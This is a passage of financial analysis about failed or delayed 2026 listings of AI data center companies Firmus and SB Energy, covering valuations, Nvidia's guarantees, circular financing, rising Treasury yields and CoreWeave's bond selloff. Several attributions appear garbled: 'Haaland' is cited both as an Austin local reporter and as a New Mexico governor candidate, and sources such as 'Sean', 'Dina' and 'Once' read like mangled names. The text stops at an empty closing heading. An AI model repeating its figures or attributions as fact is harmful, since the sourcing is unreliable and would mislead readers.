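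The formula used Firmus's expected profit in 2028, but the company's draft prospectus projected a $77 million loss for the second half of 2026 and gave no forecasts beyond June 2027. Investors therefore had to rely on estimates from analysts, including those at the underwriting banks. The research firm Morningstar put the company's debt at about $30 billion, some six times forecast profit. That implies a profit of about $5 billion a year, roughly 100 times the revenue Firmus had just reported. At A$11 a share, Firmus's shares and debt together would have been worth about $61 billion, or 12 times the forecast profit.

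Because debt and shares each made up half of the company's total value, a small disagreement about what the data centers were worth had a large effect on the value of the shares. The cut from A$11 to A$8.25 lowered the share price by 25%, but the value of the whole company by only about 13%. A fund manager needed to be only slightly more cautious than the underwriters about costs, dates or rents to reach the lower price.

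杨 draws a more alarming conclusion from the same figures: at A$8.25 each, Firmus's shares would have been worth $7 billion less than its debt. But according to AAP, the $30 billion of debt was money Firmus planned to borrow to pay for data centers. It did not owe the money yet, and would have owned the chips and buildings the loans paid for. The comparison shows how risky the finished company would be, not that Firmus was already close to insolvency. Information Age puts the cost of the whole plan at 51 billion, once in US dollars and once in what appear to be Australian dollars. A$51 billion, or about US$36 billion, fits the planned $30 billion of debt and $5 billion from the IPO much better.

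### Objections to the company and the offer

Breakingviews calculated that about 4% of Firmus's planned capacity was running, or 42 megawatts out of roughly 1 gigawatt. Sean's count, which includes the small Singapore site, is 46 megawatts out of 911, or about 5%. Ke Yan of Shenton Research told Reuters that such companies divided into those that had signed customers and secured power and those that were still planning. Firmus had signed customers, but most of its capacity was still planned or under construction.

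Several Australian fund managers gave reasons for not buying. Romano Sala Tenna of Katana struggled to make the basic arithmetic work, and Joseph Koh of Blackwattle thought there were too many unknowns. John Pearce, the chief investment officer of one of Australia's largest pension funds, found the company's story compelling but added, "It just doesn't have a compelling valuation", as quoted by Dina (2026), in *Huang*. He objected to the price, not to AI data centers in general. His fund is the kind of long-only investor that Oura had also failed to attract.

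The offer itself also put buyers off. iTnews' *Australia's Firmus to allocate half of IPO to existing investors* reported that Firmus had reserved about half of it for existing backers. These included Nvidia, Coatue, Blackstone and the trading firm Jane Street. Their willingness to pay far more than they had in August could be a sign of confidence. But a high price would also raise the value of the shares they already held, which gave them a reason to support it that new investors didn't have. With half the orders coming from insiders, outsiders could infer less from the A$11 price about what independent buyers thought.

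Existing shareholders could also sell up to 20% of their holdings from the first day of trading. Owners usually have to wait several months, so that heavy selling does not push down the price. If the right covered all existing shareholders, they could have sold about 665 million shares, slightly more than the entire IPO and about twice as many as outsiders were due to buy. An investor who bought in August could have recovered almost half of the original cost by selling a fifth of the stake at A$11.

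### Money that returns to Nvidia

Firmus hoped to raise A$7.1 billion and planned to spend about A$4.4 billion of it on servers and their installation, according to Information Age. 杨 reports that most of the proceeds would go on Nvidia chips for Batam. Nvidia would therefore have bought shares in Firmus, and Firmus would have spent its new money on Nvidia's products. Nvidia can also take a share of the revenue from renting out the Batam chips under an agreement that runs to 2034, according to 茄子's Chinese report on the August round, *狂揽130亿！英伟达投的AI基建独角兽又融资了* (2026).

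Critics call this circular financing and worry that a supplier's sales look like independent demand when the supplier has helped to pay for them. Nvidia probably provided only a small part of the money here. Firmus has committed to buy $8.3 billion of chips for Batam, and four investors shared the whole $2 billion August round. Lenders and new shareholders would have paid for most of the chips, perhaps encouraged by Nvidia's involvement. They would also have taken a different risk from Nvidia. Nvidia earns its profit when it delivers a chip, while Sean expects Firmus to earn its margin from 2027 onwards, only after it has paid its suppliers and landlords.

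Nvidia supports many other customers too. According to an analysis by The Information, which Dina summarizes, it has committed more than $170 billion to AI cloud companies and other large customers. Up to $164.5 billion of this is guarantees and similar commitments, including promises to pay landlords if tenants default and to buy computing capacity. A little over $7 billion is direct investment in AI cloud companies. Nvidia may therefore never have to pay most of the total, but if demand for computing power collapsed, it would face claims on its guarantees just as its chip sales were falling. Something similar happened to the telecom equipment makers Lucent and Nortel after 2000, when customers they had lent money to went bankrupt.

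But supplier finance is common, and it does no harm if the final users pay enough to cover the costs. Firmus's final users are mainly Meta and OpenAI.

### The case for Firmus

Sean describes the company's contracts as multi-year and "take-or-pay", meaning that customers owe the rent whether or not they use the chips. Such contracts are much firmer than a forecast of demand, but their value is less clear. The directors' letter in the annual accounts gives $19.4 billion of future contracts with large technology firms, while the IPO document reportedly gave $72.8 billion. The difference gave Firmus a good reason to ask for much more than in August if it came from newly signed contracts, but not if the two documents merely count different things.

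Firmus also argues that it builds quickly. It makes its own modular units, which combine power supply, liquid cooling and server racks, and says they allow "faster deployment" at lower cost. Robert Yin of Coatue, which led the April round, argued that demand for AI was growing faster than the infrastructure to support it, which would make speed valuable. The Melbourne site gives some support to Firmus's claim that it builds quickly. In March, Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed AI Startup Firmus Signs New Contract Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported an agreement to install about 18,400 Nvidia chips at a new data center there for an unnamed customer. That many chips would use roughly 40 megawatts, so this is probably the 42-megawatt site that now serves Meta. If so, Firmus took about seven months from contract to operation. But it was fitting out a hall in CDC's building, which is much easier than developing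 a site like Batam, where it plans a 360-megawatt campus.

The long-term growth the board mentioned depends on repeating this at about 20 times the present scale. An investor who expected Firmus to finish everything by 2028 at the planned cost could reasonably have paid A$11, but would have received little compensation for the risk that Firmus would miss that deadline or exceed that budget.

### The search for private money

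Within weeks of the withdrawal, Nvidia was discussing investing hundreds of millions of dollars in Firmus, according to The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Back GPU Cloud Provider Firmus After Investors Balk*. On 29 October, Cedar News' *Scrapped Firmus float casts doubt on billions in AI data centre builds* (2026) reported, citing regulatory filings, that billions of dollars of planned chip purchases were in doubt. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in mid-November, and The Information's *Nscale, Firmus Deals Hinge on Nvidia Extending Investment Sprint* reported that the Firmus deal depended on whether Nvidia would keep investing without him. Huang's return on 23 November removed the uncertainty caused by his departure.

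As of 15 November, Firmus was still looking for private money, according to Sean, and up to $550 million of advance payments for the Batam chips were due by December. The 30 November deadline has since passed with no report of a listing, so Firmus probably now owes some investors bonus shares, which will reduce other shareholders' stakes. The sum that Nvidia was discussing might cover the advance payments, in which case much of it would go back to Nvidia, but it would be far less than the $5 billion that Firmus had hoped to raise from the IPO. If Firmus does find new investors, a price below about A$4.50 a share would suggest that the August valuation was also too high, though a company this short of time may have to accept less than its shares are worth.

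## SB Energy and the risk of one customer and one unbuilt site

SB Energy wanted a valuation of $50 billion to $60 billion, about twice what Firmus had asked for, but it had no data center in operation. Its main asset was OpenAI's agreement to rent nearly everything it planned to build, most of it at a single site in southern Ohio. The value of the shares therefore depended on whether SB Energy could finish that site and whether OpenAI could pay the rent.

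SB Energy started in 2019 as a developer of renewable power. According to Latitude Media, it turned to AI in 2025, when it bought Studio 151, a firm that builds and runs data centers. In June 2026 its only working assets were still solar farms and batteries in California and Texas. It had 223 employees, according to Renaissance Capital.

This existing business is small, and it may not be growing. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $138.7 million, up 66% from a year earlier, according to BNN Bloomberg's *SoftBank-backed SB Energy files for U.S. IPO as AI turbocharges infrastructure demand* (2026). But revenue for the first nine months was $177.1 million, up only 8%, according to Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), an automated summary of the prospectus as of 19 November. Subtracting the first-half figures implies that third-quarter revenue fell by about half,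 from $81 million to $38 million.

The table shows the three data center sites. Capacity here means only the power that reaches the computers. The Ohio site would need 10 gigawatts in total, because cooling and other equipment also use power.

| Site | Tenant | Computing capacity | Share of total | Construction | First rent expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos, Austin, Texas | SoftBank affiliate | 50 megawatts | Under 1% | Under way | Late 2026 |
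| Milam County, Texas | OpenAI | 753 megawatts | 9% | Under way | – |
| PORTS-Pike, Ohio | OpenAI | 8,000 megawatts | 91% | Not started | 2028 at the earliest |

### The size of the backlog

According to its filing, SB Energy has a backlog of $439 billion, which is the revenue its customers have contracted to pay in the future. Of this, $430 billion is data center rent, and most of the remaining $9 billion presumably comes from selling solar power. Some press reports give the rent figure as the whole backlog.

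*全球最大数据中心融资遇阻！ 软银旗下SB Energy IPO延期，500亿美元估值遭质疑*, the Chinese journalist 卜's summary of the New York Times report that Semafor also used, treats the whole $439 billion as OpenAI's rent for the Ohio site over about 20 years from 2028. This is somewhat too high. SoftBank will pay about $2.5 billion over 15 years for Cosmos, according to a passage of the prospectus quoted in *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (Haaland, 2026), an article for a local newspaper in Austin. OpenAI's part is therefore about $427 billion, or 97% of the total. If rent is proportional to capacity, about $390 billion of that is for Ohio and $37 billion for Milam County.

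The Ohio lease almost certainly runs for 20 years, the length given in both Nvidia's quarterly report and Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026), an announcement by SB Energy's lawyers. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) gave the length as 10 years. Over 20 years, OpenAI's rent averages roughly $21 billion a year, about 100 times SB Energy's revenue in 2025.

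The backlog is revenue, not profit. SB Energy expects to spend $173 billion on building the data centers, which leaves $257 billion of the backlog to cover interest, running costs and taxes before shareholders receive anything. Much of the rent would also not arrive until the 2040s, which makes it worth far less today.

### What has to happen first

SB Energy needs permits before it can build. It has told investors that Cosmos has all the important ones, but Cosmos is the smallest site. The Ohio data center would cover about 2,700 acres of private land next to a former uranium enrichment plant. SB Energy applied to the Army Corps of Engineers for a permit on 27 May 2026, according to its *FAST-41 Initiation Notice*, a request for help from the federal council that coordinates permits for large projects. The environmental review covers protected bats, among other things, and protecting bats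 can restrict the months when a developer can cut down trees.

Almost all of the site's power is to come from new gas plants with a capacity of 9.2 gigawatts. SiliconANGLE puts their cost at $33 billion, plus $4.2 billion for transmission lines. SB Energy says it develops both data centers and power plants, but it told investors that "we do not expect to own or operate" the Ohio gas plants. A different SoftBank affiliate is developing them, and the US government will own them. US officials say Japan is paying for them under a 2025 trade deal, yet SB Energy described them in its filing as not yet financed, contracted or built. SB Energy's shareholders would thus not bear any cost overruns at the gas plants, but they would have no control over the schedule, and the site cannot earn rent without electricity. In Latitude Media's view, the regional grid is too short of capacity to supply the whole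 site instead.

Then SB Energy has to build the data center, and it has never completed one. It is to build the first 4.25 gigawatts in nine phases. Nvidia expects the first phase to be ready in its 2029 fiscal year, which begins around the end of January 2028. Rent starts separately for each phase, so a problem with one building need not hold up the others, but a late gas plant could delay several at once.

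Paying for construction is also difficult. SB Energy estimates its total construction spending at $176 billion over roughly six years, or about $29 billion a year. At the end of September it had just under $1 billion of cash it could spend freely, and $1.2 billion of debt due within a year. In January, SoftBank and OpenAI together invested $1 billion, and the investment firm Ares added $800 million, according to OpenAI (2026). In May, SB Energy sold its first junk bonds, for the Cosmos site, with the law firm Milbank (2026) among the advisers.

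The IPO would raise $5 billion to $7 billion, about 3% or 4% of the total cost of the data centers. It matters more than that suggests because lenders want shareholders to bear the first losses. Even if lenders covered 90% of the cost, shareholders would have to provide about $17 billion, and the IPO would supply less than half of that. Unlike Oura, which could keep its shares and wait, SB Energy needs new funding to continue. Analysts thought that SoftBank might eventually have to accept a much lower valuation and a smaller sale.

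Finally, OpenAI has to pay about $21 billion a year until the late 2040s. SB Energy said in its filing that it was "substantially dependent on OpenAI". 卜 reports that investors had begun to doubt OpenAI's prospects because the price of AI output was falling and free Chinese models were taking customers from American ones. OpenAI had also postponed its own IPO, which would have raised money for these payments. If OpenAI stopped paying, SB Energy could look for other tenants, but very few companies could use 8 gigawatts in one place.

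### How SB Energy paid its tenant

OpenAI received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, when it agreed to lease the Milam County site. It holds about 4 million of them, worth an estimated $5.5 billion, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion*. OpenAI can buy the shares for one cent each, according to SentiSense's *SB Energy files for IPO backed by Nvidia's $3 billion investment*, so each warrant is worth almost as much as a share. If SB Energy is valued at $50 billion to $60 billion, the warrants are worth roughly a tenth of the company.

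The warrants SB Energy gave OpenAI are in effect a discount paid in shares. SB Energy accounts for them that way, subtracting their cost from its lease revenue, according to w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq*. The warrants were valued at $3.6 billion before the estimate rose, and even that is about a tenth of the roughly $37 billion that OpenAI will probably pay for the Milam County site.

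Landlords often offer incentives to a large first tenant, and the warrants give OpenAI a reason to want its landlord to succeed. But $5.5 billion is little more than 1% of the rent OpenAI has promised. If OpenAI could no longer afford the buildings, the warrants would be unlikely to persuade it to keep them. New shareholders' stakes also shrink whenever OpenAI turns warrants into shares.

The warrants make SB Energy's accounts hard to read. While they remain outstanding, the company treats them as a debt, so it records a loss when its estimated share price goes up. These losses, which involved no cash, made up most of the $3.2 billion it lost in the first half of 2026.

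### What Nvidia has guaranteed

SB Energy calls Nvidia a "residual value guarantor", but Nvidia's description of the agreement sounds more like a rent guarantee. If OpenAI's leasing affiliate defaults in certain ways, Nvidia has to cover defined parts of the lease and power payments, up to $105 billion. The guarantee applies only to the first 4.25 gigawatts. It ends early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating, which suggests lenders were unwilling to rely on OpenAI's promise alone.

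The data center backlog averages about $49 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the guaranteed part of the Ohio site would bring in about $208 billion of rent, and Nvidia's limit would cover at most half of that. The remaining 3.75 gigawatts account for about another $183 billion. According to SiliconANGLE, Nvidia has an option to guarantee this part too, and if it declines, OpenAI has to find another guarantor.

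Nvidia's guarantee for each phase generally takes effect only when that phase's lease begins. If OpenAI ran out of money when five of the nine phases were open, Nvidia would owe part of the rent on those five and normally nothing on the other four. SB Energy would be left with half-finished buildings, the debt from building them and no tenant. The guarantee therefore helps SB Energy least during construction, when a company that has never finished a data center most needs help.

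In return for its guarantee, Nvidia gets a site that will use its chips almost exclusively. It can afford the risk now, since it made about $117 billion of operating profit in the six months to July 2026, more than the whole guarantee. But OpenAI is most likely to default if demand for AI falls, which would also reduce Nvidia's profits.

According to 卜, Nvidia originally planned to support the project with up to $250 billion but cut this to $105 billion after its own investors questioned the risk. It also reportedly cut its planned investment in SB Energy's shares from $3 billion to $1.5 billion. Both cuts may be smaller than they appear. Covering the whole Ohio site on the same terms would take about $200 billion, so the earlier figure may have included the 3.75 gigawatts for which Nvidia now has only an option, though lenders would still have preferred a firm commitment.

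The reported cut in the share investment does not fit well with the later filing. Quartr lists $3 billion in Nvidia commitments, split equally between a purchase of shares alongside the IPO and a prepaid forward, in which Nvidia pays now for shares it will receive later. Either Nvidia restored the second half, or the earlier reports had counted only the first. Nvidia is to pay the IPO price for the shares it buys alongside the offering, so the postponement also delays at least $1.5 billion of Nvidia's money.

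### The case for relying on the contracts

Axios (2026) described SB Energy as "awash in a sea of circular financing", because OpenAI is an investor in the company and its main tenant, while Nvidia is an investor, its guarantor and, indirectly, its chip supplier. SB Energy also agreed to become a customer of OpenAI, though it has only 223 employees and so probably needs little ChatGPT. Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejected the criticism in August: "Is this circular financing? No. OpenAI will pay the lease."

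Huang is right that the rent is supposed to come from OpenAI and, ultimately, from OpenAI's customers. A developer with a 20-year lease is in a much better position than one that builds before finding tenants. Latitude Media mentions Fermi America, a Texas data center company that filed for an IPO in 2025 with no revenue and no customers.

SB Energy's contracts also protect it from the risk that new chips will make old ones obsolete, which Firmus faces. SB Energy's tenants supply their own servers and chips, so OpenAI would bear most of the loss. Buildings and power connections last through several generations of chips, as Huang also said, and another tenant could use them if computing power were still scarce. The US government also supports the project, and the Department of Energy (2026) argues that it will lower energy prices and create thousands of jobs in southern Ohio.

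These are good reasons to think the Ohio site would be valuable once it was open and OpenAI was paying, but weaker reasons to pay $50 billion or more for SB Energy in 2026. The contracts don't get the site built, and Huang's answer depends on OpenAI having the money. Even an investor with complete confidence in OpenAI's prospects could have objected to the price.

### Opposition to data centers as a construction risk

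Local opposition can cost a developer money even when it fails to stop a project, because interest on construction loans accumulates while a permit is in dispute and rent arrives later. A recent example for investors in September was Project Jupiter, a data center campus that Oracle is developing in New Mexico, also for OpenAI. According to one report, residents objected to its effects on water and air, and the State Land Office refused an application for a gas pipeline. By then the project's loan was trading well below its face value. Deb Haaland, the Democratic candidate for governor, promised to pause all new data centers in the state if elected.

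Ohio was quickly becoming a center of the same dispute. The Ohio campus would depend on gas more than most, but state officials probably have less power over its supply because the gas plants would be on federal land and have federal support. The data center itself would be on private land and may still need state and local permits.

Texas Governor Greg Abbott had recently ordered a pause in the construction of new data centers, according to 卜. The pause doesn't seem to have stopped SB Energy's two Texas projects, which the company still listed as under construction in November. In a letter to Abbott on 7 August, SB Energy (2026) supported more "transparency and accountability" for large electricity users and said it had come to Texas to pay for the energy infrastructure it needed.

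The company's conduct in Austin does not fit well with that letter. Haaland, the local reporter, writes that SB Energy's spokesperson repeatedly suggested that the Cosmos site would not be a data center. The spokesperson was still calling it a research and development center in the week before the filing, but the prospectus described it as a data center dozens of times. Both descriptions may be partly true, since chip engineers from another SoftBank company have moved in. But neighbors who learn about a data center from a stock market filing are unlikely to trust what the developer tells them next.

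In Ohio, SB Energy plans cooling systems that reuse their water, and it says its spending on the grid will also benefit other users. Building new power plants would address the complaint that data centers take electricity from everyone else, but not concerns about air quality, since nearly all the new power would come from burning gas.

On 3 November, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, according to a CNBC count that Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Votes elsewhere don't bind Pike County, where the Ohio site lies, but they make it harder for SB Energy to assume that future sites will get permits quickly. A valuation of $50 billion or more probably reflects some hope of further sites.

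### From September to December

SB Energy had hoped to list in September. In mid-September it arranged a call in which Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, and Sachin Katti, its head of infrastructure, spoke to investors about the Ohio site's prospects. Some investors took the call itself as a sign that SB Energy knew about their doubts. OpenAI also had a financial interest in the IPO. About 1.73 million of its warrants become exercisable when the IPO is priced, according to SentiSense, and these were worth some $2.4 billion at the estimated value.

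By 21 September the call had not brought in enough buyers within the price range that SB Energy and its advisers had in mind, and the listing had slipped to mid or late October. SB Energy had never published this range, so the underwriters were gauging demand from private conversations with funds rather than formal orders.

Two days later, Bloomberg gave a less worrying account. *SB에너지, IPO 착수...SEC 심사 마무리되면 로드쇼* (황, 2026), a Korean version of its story, reported that SB Energy was ready to begin its roadshow as soon as the SEC finished reviewing the filing. The company had submitted an amended prospectus on 21 September, so the review was evidently still going on, and it may well have ruled out a September listing by itself. But the review can't explain why the underwriters were short of buyers, and it only weakly explains the next delay. On 22 October, The Information reported that SB Energy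 was considering listing in December or 2027. 金融界's *手握4300亿美元远期合同仍难打动投资者！软银旗下SB Energy考虑推迟IPO，600亿美元估值遇冷* (2026), which relayed that report, attributed the possible delay to investors' fading interest in data center IPOs, unstable AI cloud shares and a jump in yields on some CoreWeave bonds.

The same article put the target valuation at $60 billion, compared with $50 billion or more in September. SB Energy may not have raised its price, because the September figure could have been pre-money and the new one post-money, including up to $7 billion from the public and Nvidia's investment. Either way, there was no sign in October that it had lowered its price to attract buyers.

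SB Energy's accounts suggest that its estimated value fell. The company lost $3.2 billion in the first half of the year but only $1.9 billion in the first nine months, which implies a profit of about $1.3 billion from July to September. Its ordinary business can't have earned that. The most likely source is a drop in the estimated value of the warrants, which would have reversed part of the earlier loss. A lower share price would cause such a drop, and a later IPO would cause a smaller one. The two loss figures may also differ slightly in what they include.

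As of early December, SB Energy had not withdrawn its filing, but it had not announced a price range or a roadshow either, so a listing before the end of the year was unlikely. In its November update, the company added accounts up to the end of September, which should remain recent enough for an IPO under SEC rules until about mid-February 2027.

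## Interest rates and the debt of AI companies

Much of SB Energy's rent would not arrive until the 2040s, but the company would have to borrow heavily long before then. Rising interest rates reduce the value of such distant income and make the borrowing more expensive. Rates were rising when most of the autumn's listings stalled.

### Interest rates from September to December

On 16 September 2026, the day before Holtec postponed its IPO, the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to a range of 3.75% to 4%. It had last raised the rate in July 2023, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Fed announces 1st interest rate hike in over 3 years* (2026). The Federal Reserve (2026) announced that all 12 members of its rate-setting committee had voted for the increase. Soaring energy prices had driven up inflation, according to CBS News' *Federal Reserve raises interest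 rates for the first time since 2023*, and officials expected inflation to reach 3.7% for the year, against a goal of 2%.

The Fed's rate applies to overnight loans between banks. A data center earns money over decades, so investors compare it with long-term lending, above all with the yield on ten-year US government bonds, or Treasuries. A bond's yield is the annual return it offers at its current price. When the price falls, the yield rises, because a new buyer pays less for the same future payments. Investors consider Treasuries almost free of default risk, so other borrowers have to offer higher yields.

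The ten-year Treasury yield passed 5% in late summer, before the Fed acted, and kept climbing (24/7 Wall St., *10-Year Treasury Yield Pulls Back to 5.22% After a Relentless Climb*, 2026). On 7 October, two days before Firmus withdrew, it reached 5.368%, its highest level since 2002, and then settled near 5.29% (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close lower as Treasury yields touch multi-year highs*, 2026). By late November it had fallen to 4.85% (24/7 Wall St., *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.85% as Buyers Chase Duration*, 2026), even though the Fed was preparing to raise its own rate again (Tiarsmith, *Bond Buyers Are Pulling the 10-Year Treasury Yield Lower*, 2026). Stronger jobs data then helped push the yield back above 5% at the start of December (Once, *10-year Treasury yield pushes back above 5%*, 2026). The Fed's next decision is due on 9 December.

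*10-Year Treasury Yield History* (Vizer, 2026) gives the yield on 4 December as 5.01%, up 0.9 percentage points in a year, and attributes the whole increase to the real yield, the part of the return above expected inflation. This hurts a growing company more than an increase caused by expected inflation, because investors who expect more inflation can also expect the company to charge higher prices later, which offsets some of the damage.

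### What SB Energy's rent is worth today

A dollar due in the future is worth less than a dollar now, because an investor could put today's dollar into a bond and have more later. If *r* is the yearly return that investors require and *C* with a number is the payment due after that many years, the present value of a series of payments is:

PV = C₁ ÷ (1 + r) + C₂ ÷ (1 + r)² + … + Cₙ ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ

At a required return of 8%, $100 due in one year is worth $92.59 today, and $100 due in 20 years is worth $21.45. Raising the required return to 10% lowers these values to $90.91 and $14.86, a drop of less than 2% for the first payment and 31% for the second.

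Almost all of SB Energy's $439 billion backlog is due years from now. Suppose it arrives in equal payments of $21.95 billion at the end of each year from 2028 to 2047. The table shows what the backlog would be worth at the end of 2026, before and after subtracting the $173 billion cost of the data centers, which is spread evenly over 2027 to 2032 and discounted in the same way. The later starting date delays the income by two years but not the spending.

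| Required return | First payment | Value of the backlog today | Left after construction costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2028 | $200 billion | $66 billion |
| 8% | 2030 | $171 billion | $38 billion |
| 10% | 2028 | $170 billion | $44 billion |
| 10% | 2030 | $140 billion | $15 billion |

Even if everything stays on schedule, discounting at 8% removes more than half of the backlog's headline value. A two-year delay reduces the backlog's value about as much as raising the required return from 8% to 10%.

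The backlog is revenue, not profit, so running costs and taxes still have to be subtracted from the last column. Interest does not, because the required return already covers it. Spreading the backlog evenly is a generous assumption, because OpenAI will start paying for the Ohio buildings one phase at a time, so the full rent cannot arrive in 2028. However, the buildings should still be worth something in 2047. If they kept their full original value, which is unlikely, that would add $34 billion to the present value at a required return of 8%, or $23 billion at 10%.

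An investor who required a return of 8% and trusted the construction schedule could just about justify the $50 billion to $60 billion that SB Energy wanted. An investor who required 10% would have had to count on further sites or a high value for the old buildings. Investors could therefore disagree about the IPO even if they had the same view of OpenAI and the construction schedule.

The autumn rise in Treasury yields explains only part of a gap that large. The ten-year yield rose by less than 0.4 points from late summer to the October peak. Raising the required return from 8% to 8.4% reduces the value of the backlog by about 3%, and what is left after construction costs by about 7%, from $66 billion to $61 billion. For the required return to reach 10%, investors would also have to demand much more compensation for the risk that the site is late or the tenant cannot pay.

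### When borrowing costs more

Higher rates also reduce the profit itself, because the developer pays more interest. Huxiu describes this as a source of pressure on data center companies in addition to discounting. The effect depends on how much of the building the developer finances with debt.

A hypothetical data center costs $10 billion and earns $900 million a year after running costs. The table shows what remains for shareholders after interest, with the return on the money they put in shown in brackets. It leaves out taxes and loan repayments.

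| Interest rate on the debt | Half debt ($5 billion) | Nine-tenths debt ($9 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | $500 million (10%) | $180 million (18%) |
| 9% | $450 million (9%) | $90 million (9%) |
| 10% | $400 million (8%) | Nothing |

At an interest rate of 8%, the more indebted developer earns its shareholders nearly twice the return of the more cautious one, which is why developers borrow so much. If the rate rises by one percentage point, the more indebted developer loses half its profit, while the more cautious one loses a tenth. If it rises by two points, the more indebted developer makes no profit.

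Firmus planned to owe about $30 billion and make an operating profit of about $5 billion a year, according to Morningstar's figures. Raising the interest rate on that debt from 8% to 10% would cut the profit left for shareholders before tax from $2.6 billion to $2 billion a year, or by almost a quarter.

A company that has already borrowed at a fixed rate does not pay higher rates until it refinances. SB Energy and Firmus had yet to do most of their borrowing, so they were more exposed than a developer with finished buildings. This also helps explain why Nvidia's guarantee was so valuable to SB Energy. 卜 writes that it was meant to lower the cost of the project's debt. If SB Energy borrowed 90% of its construction costs, every percentage point the guarantee took off the interest rate would save it about $1.6 billion a year.

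Higher interest rates therefore gave buyers a reason to offer less than they would have in the spring. But they don't explain why sellers asked for more, as Firmus did when it more than doubled its price per share between August and October, while yields were rising. The listings also didn't return when yields fell. The ten-year yield dropped by half a percentage point between early October and late November, yet by 3 December Nscale had postponed its IPO until 2027.

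### CoreWeave's bonds

In October the extra yield investors demanded for risk rose much faster than Treasury yields, most visibly at CoreWeave. The AI cloud company had expanded from three data centers to 51 in four years, largely with borrowed money, and reportedly had $50 billion of outstanding obligations (Deutscher, 2026, *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns*). On 13 October the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya posted a chart on X showing that the yield on a $1.25 billion issue of CoreWeave bonds had briefly passed 15%. Elon Musk replied "Yikes". The next day CoreWeave's shares fell more than 15.5%.

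A hypothetical bond that pays 9% interest and has five years left would have to fall to about 80 cents on the dollar to yield 15%. CoreWeave's interest payments on its existing bonds stay the same whatever their price, but the yield indicates roughly the interest rate new lenders would ask for. If CoreWeave had to pay 15% instead of 9% on its next $10 billion of borrowing, it would owe an extra $600 million a year in interest.

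The yield on a company's bonds also affects what investors will pay for its shares. Lenders are paid before shareholders, so few investors would buy the shares for an expected return of less than 15% when they could get 15% from the bonds. At that rate, profits expected in the 2030s are worth much less today. The chart gave bond traders no new information, since their own trades had produced it. The size of the fall suggests that many shareholders had not been watching the bond market.

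CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, wrote to employees that the market sometimes "misunderstands and acts irrationally", and that the company's backlog more than covered its debts. The backlog was $104 billion in June, about twice the reported obligations, and a fall in bond prices does not change what Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have contracted to pay. But the comparison has the same weakness as SB Energy's, because CoreWeave has to pay for electricity, buildings and staff out of that revenue before it can repay anyone, and some debts may fall due before the matching revenue arrives. Luis Alvarado, a bond strategist at Wells Fargo, called its balance sheet "relatively bad" compared with those of other AI cloud companies.

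Investors also sold shares in those other companies. TeraWulf, Hut 8 and DigitalOcean each fell more than 10% that day, and the software company Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to build data centers, fell 8.8%. In *Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others*, the Reuters analysis that KSL carried, Wang (2026) attributed the selloff in CoreWeave's shares and bonds partly to the rise in interest rates. That is plausible, given how much CoreWeave owes. But Treasury yields had fallen from their peak the week before, so the immediate cause was more likely doubt about CoreWeave itself.

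Short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price, profited from the fall. By 23 October they had made about $6 billion on paper that month from five companies that run data centers or rent out AI chips, according to data firm Ortex's figures in 金融界's *空头围猎新云股* (2026). CoreWeave's shares had fallen more than 35% since the start of October, which brought short sellers nearly $1.7 billion, including $806 million on the day of the 15.5% fall (24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave shorts collected $806 million in paper profit in a single day* (2026)).

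Short sellers had sold about $17 billion of the five companies' shares, equal to between 20% and 26% of each company's freely traded stock. Not all of these positions are necessarily bets that a company will fail, because some bondholders short a company's shares as a hedge. Short sellers' October gains also came after some of the shares had risen strongly earlier in the year. They made $2.94 billion that month on Nebius, another AI cloud company, but were still down $3.33 billion on it for 2026.

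### Project Jupiter's loan and the cost of insuring Meta

Lenders to Project Jupiter, Oracle's planned campus for OpenAI in New Mexico, were worried before CoreWeave's bonds were in the news. By the time SB Energy's delay became public in September, the project's $18 billion loan was trading at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, according to 卜, which put it $1.6 billion to $2 billion below face value. The main cause of the discount was local opposition to the campus.

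The discount also made new loans to similar projects more expensive. If the loan paid 8% interest and was due in five years, it would yield nearly 11% at 90 cents on the dollar. A lender who could buy it at that price would have little reason to lend to SB Energy's Ohio site at a much lower rate. Both projects were unfinished, depended on OpenAI as the tenant, and needed gas that might arrive late.

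Insuring larger companies' debt against default also became more expensive. Investors do this by buying credit default swaps, for which they pay a yearly premium. *四季度或再迎AI发债潮*, a Chinese report by 杨 on expected AI bond sales, puts the premium on 20 October at a record $114,800 for $10 million of Meta's debt and up to $343,000, also a record, for the same amount of Oracle's. Two days later Meta's premium reached another high after the company raised the lower end of its 2026 capital spending forecast to $135 billion, according to CNA's *Meta's credit risk indicator hits record high on increased AI spending plan* (2026).

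The premiums imply a roughly 2% yearly chance of default for Meta and nearly 6% for Oracle, under the market's usual assumption that lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default. These are probably overestimates, since sellers of insurance also charge for bearing the risk. None of the companies whose premiums had jumped had defaulted or signaled that it might, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Why are credit default swaps unnerving AI investors?* (2026).

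Part of the increase came from the amount of debt rather than doubts about any one borrower. 杨 reports that companies around the world had issued more than $450 billion of bonds in 2026 to pay for AI, and that investors expected another wave once the technology companies published their results. Some were selling bonds they held to make room for new ones. Others bought insurance because they owned so much debt that depended on the same industry. Trading in swaps on ten of the largest cloud companies and chipmakers reached $140 billion in the first nine months, about eight times the figure for the same period of 2025. Smaller borrowers such as Firmus had to find lenders in the same market.

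### Why SoftBank could borrow when SB Energy could not sell shares

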